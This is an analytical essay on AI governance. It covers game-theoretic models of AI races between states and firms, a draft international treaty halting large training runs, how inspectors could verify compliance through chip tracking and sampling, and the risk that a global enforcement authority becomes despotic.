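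The number of parties matters because parties sometimes break their promises. Suppose each party to an agreement has a 0.95 probability of keeping its word, independently of the others. The probability that every party does so is 0.95², or about 0.90, with two parties and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, with ten.

| Parties | All hold, if each is 95% reliable | All hold, if each is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
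| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Only parties able to cause the harm belong in this calculation, so a country without large data centres can sign without making the agreement more fragile. Real governments also watch one another, so they may tend to keep or break a rule together. In that case, the chance that all ten comply is above 60%, but a failure would probably involve several of them at once.

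As AI gets cheaper, an order has to bind more parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 advanced chips today would take about 370 in three years and 41 in five. At 2025 prices, the cost of the chips would fall over those five years from roughly $310 million, which very few organisations can afford, to $1.3 million, which thousands can.

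An agreement between two governments may work only for a while. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, they thought the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), the philosopher Brian Wong worries that fanatical groups and rogue states might use uncontrollable AI agents for extortion. He thinks Washington and Beijing should track such groups together, since both would be targets.

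### When is racing the better choice?

Even two parties may fail to agree if each does better by racing. In the game below, A's result comes first, and *x* is what a country gets if it races while the other holds back. The numbers are invented.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **A races** | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *x* is 5, racing dominates, and this is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that Keohane's institutions were meant to solve through repetition.

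But a lone racer also suffers from any disaster it causes. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that the racer would count as −15. Then *x* is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15, or 3. If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when *p* is 0.5 or more, so mutual restraint is stable once each side thinks the other is at least that likely to restrain. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither side gains by stopping alone.

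People who write about AI disagree about which of the two games applies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the companies in the first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence puts states in the second, which they call a trust dilemma. If, as the racers assume, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy in the country that won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that races because it expects its rival to do so may be causing its rival to race.

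*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the best reason to doubt that danger will restrain anyone. A global disaster harms a country whether or not that country caused it, so if A is sure that B will race, the disaster appears in both of A's options and cancels out. In the table, subtracting 10 from both of A's results in the right-hand column leaves A with −10 if it restrains and −9 if it races, so A still races. This reasoning is correct when B will race regardless and a second racer adds no danger. It doesn't apply if B would stop on seeing A stop, and A's own project may well add to the danger. Fear alone is therefore not enough, and each side also needs some evidence that the other might stop.

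Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the disaster would have to be. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, and *C* is the cost of that loss compared with the benefit of winning safely. With two equally capable states, little uncertainty about the technology and a winner who takes everything, their formulas give these results:

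- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

A government that counted human extinction as ten times worse than losing the race would therefore stop by itself. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. An unequal race is harder to stop. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. American officials have warned of something like this. But the model is too simple to settle the matter, because each state chooses only once and the loser gives up when the winner finishes. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

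### Enmity, numbers and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as an article in 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race, and it covers more than two competitors. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

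Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

The table gives the results for μ = 1, along with those from a second formula for teams that know everyone's capability.

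| Teams | Enmity | Disaster, if nobody knows | Disaster, if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams helps much more with two teams than with five, so better relations between Washington and Beijing would do the most good before other countries catch up. More surprisingly, information about rivals can make the race less safe, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while one who doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to.

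This seems to contradict Keohane, who thinks information helps states cooperate, but the teams in this model have no agreement to check and cannot respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond to each other. They may speed up or slow down whenever they like, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge.

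When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable but pacing is. In between, the firms could settle into either, depending on what each expects of the other. The two boundaries are

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α,

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up until *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms slow down. Faster safety research could therefore help to prevent a race as well as make the resulting AI safer.

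Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms hide new models for some time before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at middling levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They assume firms care only about profit. Pacing would be easier for firms that also cared about the people a disaster would kill.

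Qi Haotian of Peking University reaches a similar view without a formal model. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi (2025) argues that states tend to cooperate on high risks that are easy to identify, even when they distrust each other, and to race when such risks are hard to identify. By this reasoning, governments might agree about data leaks in a power grid long before they agree about AI in military command. Loss of control is among the risks that testing is most likely to miss.

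### What each order would change

Each order would try to make restraint worthwhile by changing a different part of the game. In the harder version, a player that races alone gets a payoff of 5.

Zhao's relational rationality would change what governments aim for. Suppose each government adds a fraction *w* of the other's result to its own. If the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4 + 4*w* and racing is worth 5. If the rival races, restraint is worth 5*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases restraint is better once *w* is above 0.25, which means a government would need to care just over a quarter as much about its rival's result as about its own. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend common aims and joint projects to reduce enmity. But nobody can observe *w*, and a government that planned to race would have good reason to exaggerate it.

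Liberal institutions would supply information and penalties. If inspectors catch four out of five cheats, and each one caught loses trade worth 2.5, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3 (5 − 0.8 × 2.5). That changes the game to the easier one, and the inspectors' reports can help each side become 50% confident that the other is restraining itself.

Realists would threaten sabotage. If rivals had a 40% chance of destroying a lone racer's project and leaving the racer with nothing, racing alone would be worth 0.6 × 5, which is also 3. The threat does not require anyone to trust an inspector, but it works only on projects that rivals can find.

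### A halt to large training runs

A verified halt to training above a set size is a hard test for all three orders, because it would cost the leading developers most. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published a full draft treaty for such a halt in November 2025. Its main rules are:

1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.
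2. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
3. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or harder to monitor.
5. As a last resort, members may sabotage or attack a project that breaks the rules, and other members promise not to retaliate.

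The first limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Existing models could stay in use, and the technical body could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades.

The treaty also restricts research because better algorithms would undermine its chip limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed below the chip limit could hardly break the training limit. But after three more years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, the same chips could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations today in about two months. The restrictions would have to stop most of this progress, or the chip limit would soon be too high.

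#### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Governments can compare factory records with sales, look for unusual electricity use and question suppliers. Treaty members would also offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers. A sizable secret project would therefore probably have to recruit people whom intelligence agencies already knew about.

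Next, inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched it. If a company used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 0.05.

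Sampling works only on chips that the inspectors know about. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s, running at half speed, could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. If Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling into China is right, inspectors could find 99.8% of the smuggled chips and still miss enough for a violation. Inspectors may find it easier to catch a large project than to prove that no small one exists.

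"Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore recommends combining several independent methods: security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 agree that the tools for a slowdown are not available yet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

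The signatories were especially worried about companies using AI to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model can do much of this research, rules on training are no longer enough, and inspectors must also control how people run it. That would require far more intrusive checks, because a company running a model to answer customers' questions could use the same chips to design a better model.

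#### Whom each order could bind

Although the draft is a treaty, its structure is mostly realist. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern it by consensus. The two could attract or pressure almost every other country into joining, and a small state that refused could face sanctions or worse. Surprise inspections would also need the Council's consent, so either power could block an inspection of its own laboratories, and each would then have to rely on its own spies to check on the other. The halt would firmly bind small countries, but Washington and Beijing would obey only as long as both wanted to. Washington would also have to give up its lead, which it has so far refused to do.

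Liberal institutionalists could copy a better rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Under the convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, so a suspected country can't block it with its own vote. But no member has ever asked for such an inspection, perhaps because an accusation would do so much diplomatic damage. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, and the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, in 2021. Near-universal membership did not bind Syria, the government that most needed binding, though the inspectors did establish publicly what it had done.

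Trade penalties, as in the certification scheme, would work best on countries that need foreign chips or customers. They could hold together a large group of middle powers, but would have less effect on the United States and none on a criminal group that sells nothing openly.

Under Zhao's Tianxia, a world authority could inspect American and Chinese laboratories without asking either government. This would close the most serious gap in the draft, but both governments would first have to give up the veto that the draft uses to attract them. Tianxia can more realistically contribute to the aims. Scientists from both countries have already gone some way towards agreeing on these. In a 2023 statement that Wasil and Durgin quote, they asked governments to define red lines and to shut down any AI system that crossed them, along with all its copies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a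 Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by a Chinese scientist and a British-based one, calls for a UN-centred system that serves the safety of all humanity.

Shared aims would make a halt easier to negotiate, and governments that believed in it would have less reason to cheat. But inspectors would still be necessary, because even if both presidents sincerely wanted the halt, a general or company director in either country might not. Shared aims also would not restrain a group that wants to cause a disaster, so someone would have to find that group and stop it by force.

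### An authority that nobody can escape

If one of these orders succeeded, and an authority could find and stop every dangerous project on Earth, people would have to worry about what else that authority could do.

Immanuel Kant considered a similar danger in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that separate states, even with the risk of war between them, were better than one power that absorbed the others and became a universal monarchy. Laws lose force as a government's territory grows, he argued, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant preferred a federation of free states without the power to coerce its members. Such a federation could not enforce a halt on a member that wanted to leave.

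Kant predicted that the despotism would collapse, but later writers are less sure. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have usually ended because they lost a war or because new leaders lost faith in the system. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and no successful neighbours to make its leaders doubt the system. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more.

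AI could remove other weaknesses. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the East German authorities held back their forces, partly because they were unsure how the police and soldiers would behave. A government with AI police would not have that uncertainty. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022) that advanced AI could also preserve a regime's aims almost indefinitely. A human successor may abandon those aims, but a digital system can store them in many places and correct any copy that drifts.

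Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race is the greater danger to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would prevent anyone from getting that power. This is a good reply as long as the authority obeys the halt too. But the draft lets its technical body approve exceptions above the training limit, and a joint AI project under global monitoring is one possible condition for ending the halt. An authority that stopped everyone else's research and continued its own would be better placed to become despotic than any company is today.

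Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely a disaster is without the authority. Suppose that chance is 10%, the authority reduces it to 4%, and the authority itself has a 3% chance of becoming a permanent despotism. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total danger falls from 10% to 7%. If the chance of disaster were only 2% without the authority, the 3% risk of despotism would be greater than the risk the authority was meant to reduce. Nobody knows the real numbers, so an authority that people could later weaken or dissolve would be worth more than one that was slightly better at stopping AI.

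#### Limited powers

Giving the authority only a few narrow powers would reduce the danger. Its charter could let it count chips and inspect large training runs, but not tax people, command an army or regulate speech. Its powers could also expire every five years unless members renewed them.

These limits would have to tighten as AI came to need less computing power. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below one within three years. Inspectors would then need to look inside ordinary offices, and eventually homes. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that trying would be morally undesirable. The alternative is to hold back research on better algorithms, but the draft treaty does this by interviewing researchers, following their employment and placing auditors in some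 organisations. The authority would therefore have to monitor either many people's computers or a smaller number of researchers quite closely. The second seems less bad, and easier for a court to supervise.

#### Divided control

Governments could also split the authority's powers, so that one body counts the chips, another judges violations and a third decides on penalties. The draft already requires American and Chinese inspectors to jointly approve each large training run, so neither country could secretly use the system to build its own superintelligence without deceiving the other.

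This protects the two powers from each other much better than it protects everyone else from both of them. Under the draft, the Council can change the treaty for all members once the Council's own members agree. If Washington and Beijing decided to keep advanced AI for themselves, Brazil or India could recommend an amendment, but the Council would not have to adopt it. Adding several other countries to the Council would make such a deal harder, but it would also give more governments a veto over inspections, unless the Council adopted something like the chemical weapons rule.

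#### Many overlapping bodies

Dong thinks competing models of governance could also check one another, because a despot would have to capture many institutions instead of one. The objection is that a reckless developer could look for the weakest institution.

Both points are right, but they apply to different tasks. Suppose three independent inspectorates each have a 60% chance of noticing a secret project. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Now suppose five independent bodies can each license a training run, and each correctly refuses a dangerous one 95% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so a developer who applied to all of them would get a licence about 23% of the time. Overlapping bodies are therefore useful for detecting secret projects, as long as a developer needs more than one body's licence to start a run.
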